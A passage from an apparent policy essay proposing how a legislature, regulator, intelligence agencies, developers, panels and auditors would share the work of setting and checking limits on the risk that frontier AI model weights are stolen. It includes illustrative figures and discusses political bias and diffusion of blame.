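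| Task | Who does it | Illustrative figure | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the yearly probability of a catastrophe | Legislature, after public consultation | 1 in 10,000 | Voters |
| Divide the limit among developers | Regulator | All of it, with one developer | Developers, in public |
| Estimate attempts | Intelligence agencies, using developers' reports | 4, 1 and 0.2 a year | A legislative committee with security clearances |
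| Estimate the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe | Regulator, with agencies and outside testers | 1% | Developer and independent experts |
| Choose controls | Developer | SL5, or SL4 with extra controls | Regulator |
| Estimate the success probabilities that remain | Panel appointed by the regulator | 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% at SL5 | Developer and auditor |
| Check that the controls exist and work | Independent auditor | A report, not a probability | Regulator |

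The panel is necessary because an auditor can't show by testing that an OC4 operation would fail 99.6% of the time, but can check whether the isolated network has an undocumented internet connection, or whether 40 people can copy the weights when the developer claimed 12. The panel could estimate how well an accepted set of controls works when installed properly, and raise the attackers' estimated probabilities of success when the auditor finds that a developer hasn't done so.

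Technical standards could help apply a risk tolerance consistently across developers. *Bounding the Black Box* suggests that bodies such as ISO should turn a publicly agreed failure rate into enforceable requirements, but notes that nearly all current AI standards only prescribe processes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that existing AI risk management standards mainly address narrow systems. Standards bodies would therefore have few relevant standards to build on, even if a government set its limit now.

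Dividing responsibility this way would be slow. Attackers adapt, so the agencies would need to revise their figures at least once a year, and a developer would have to allow for its target becoming five times stricter while it is still installing controls. A small country might not have enough qualified people to fill the panel and the audit teams without hiring from the developers.

A more serious objection is that the government isn't neutral either. According to Alper, Trump has repeatedly played down warnings about AI and stressed the need to stay ahead of China. A government that shares this priority might choose a limit of 1 in 1,000, or tell its agencies to be optimistic about the number of attacks. It would have even more reason to do so if it owned the data centres that held the weights, as Nevo proposes. Putting the limit on harm in a statute would help, because a legislature would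 have to change it in public. But a statute would not stop an agency from lowering a secret estimate, so the legislative committee would need access to the evidence as well as the final number.

Splitting the work also makes it easier for everyone to avoid blame. After a theft, the developer could say it met its target, the auditor could say the controls were in place, and the agencies could say their figures were only estimates. One theft would not prove any of them wrong. Each body could therefore sign and date its figures when it supplies them, and the legislative committee could hold the secret ones. An investigator could then compare the figures with what happened. If the thieves used a connection the developer had failed to report, the developer would be responsible, and so would an auditor who had not looked for unreported connections. If the investigator found that a state had made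 three attempts that year, when the agency had estimated one every five years, the agency would have to explain its evidence to the committee.
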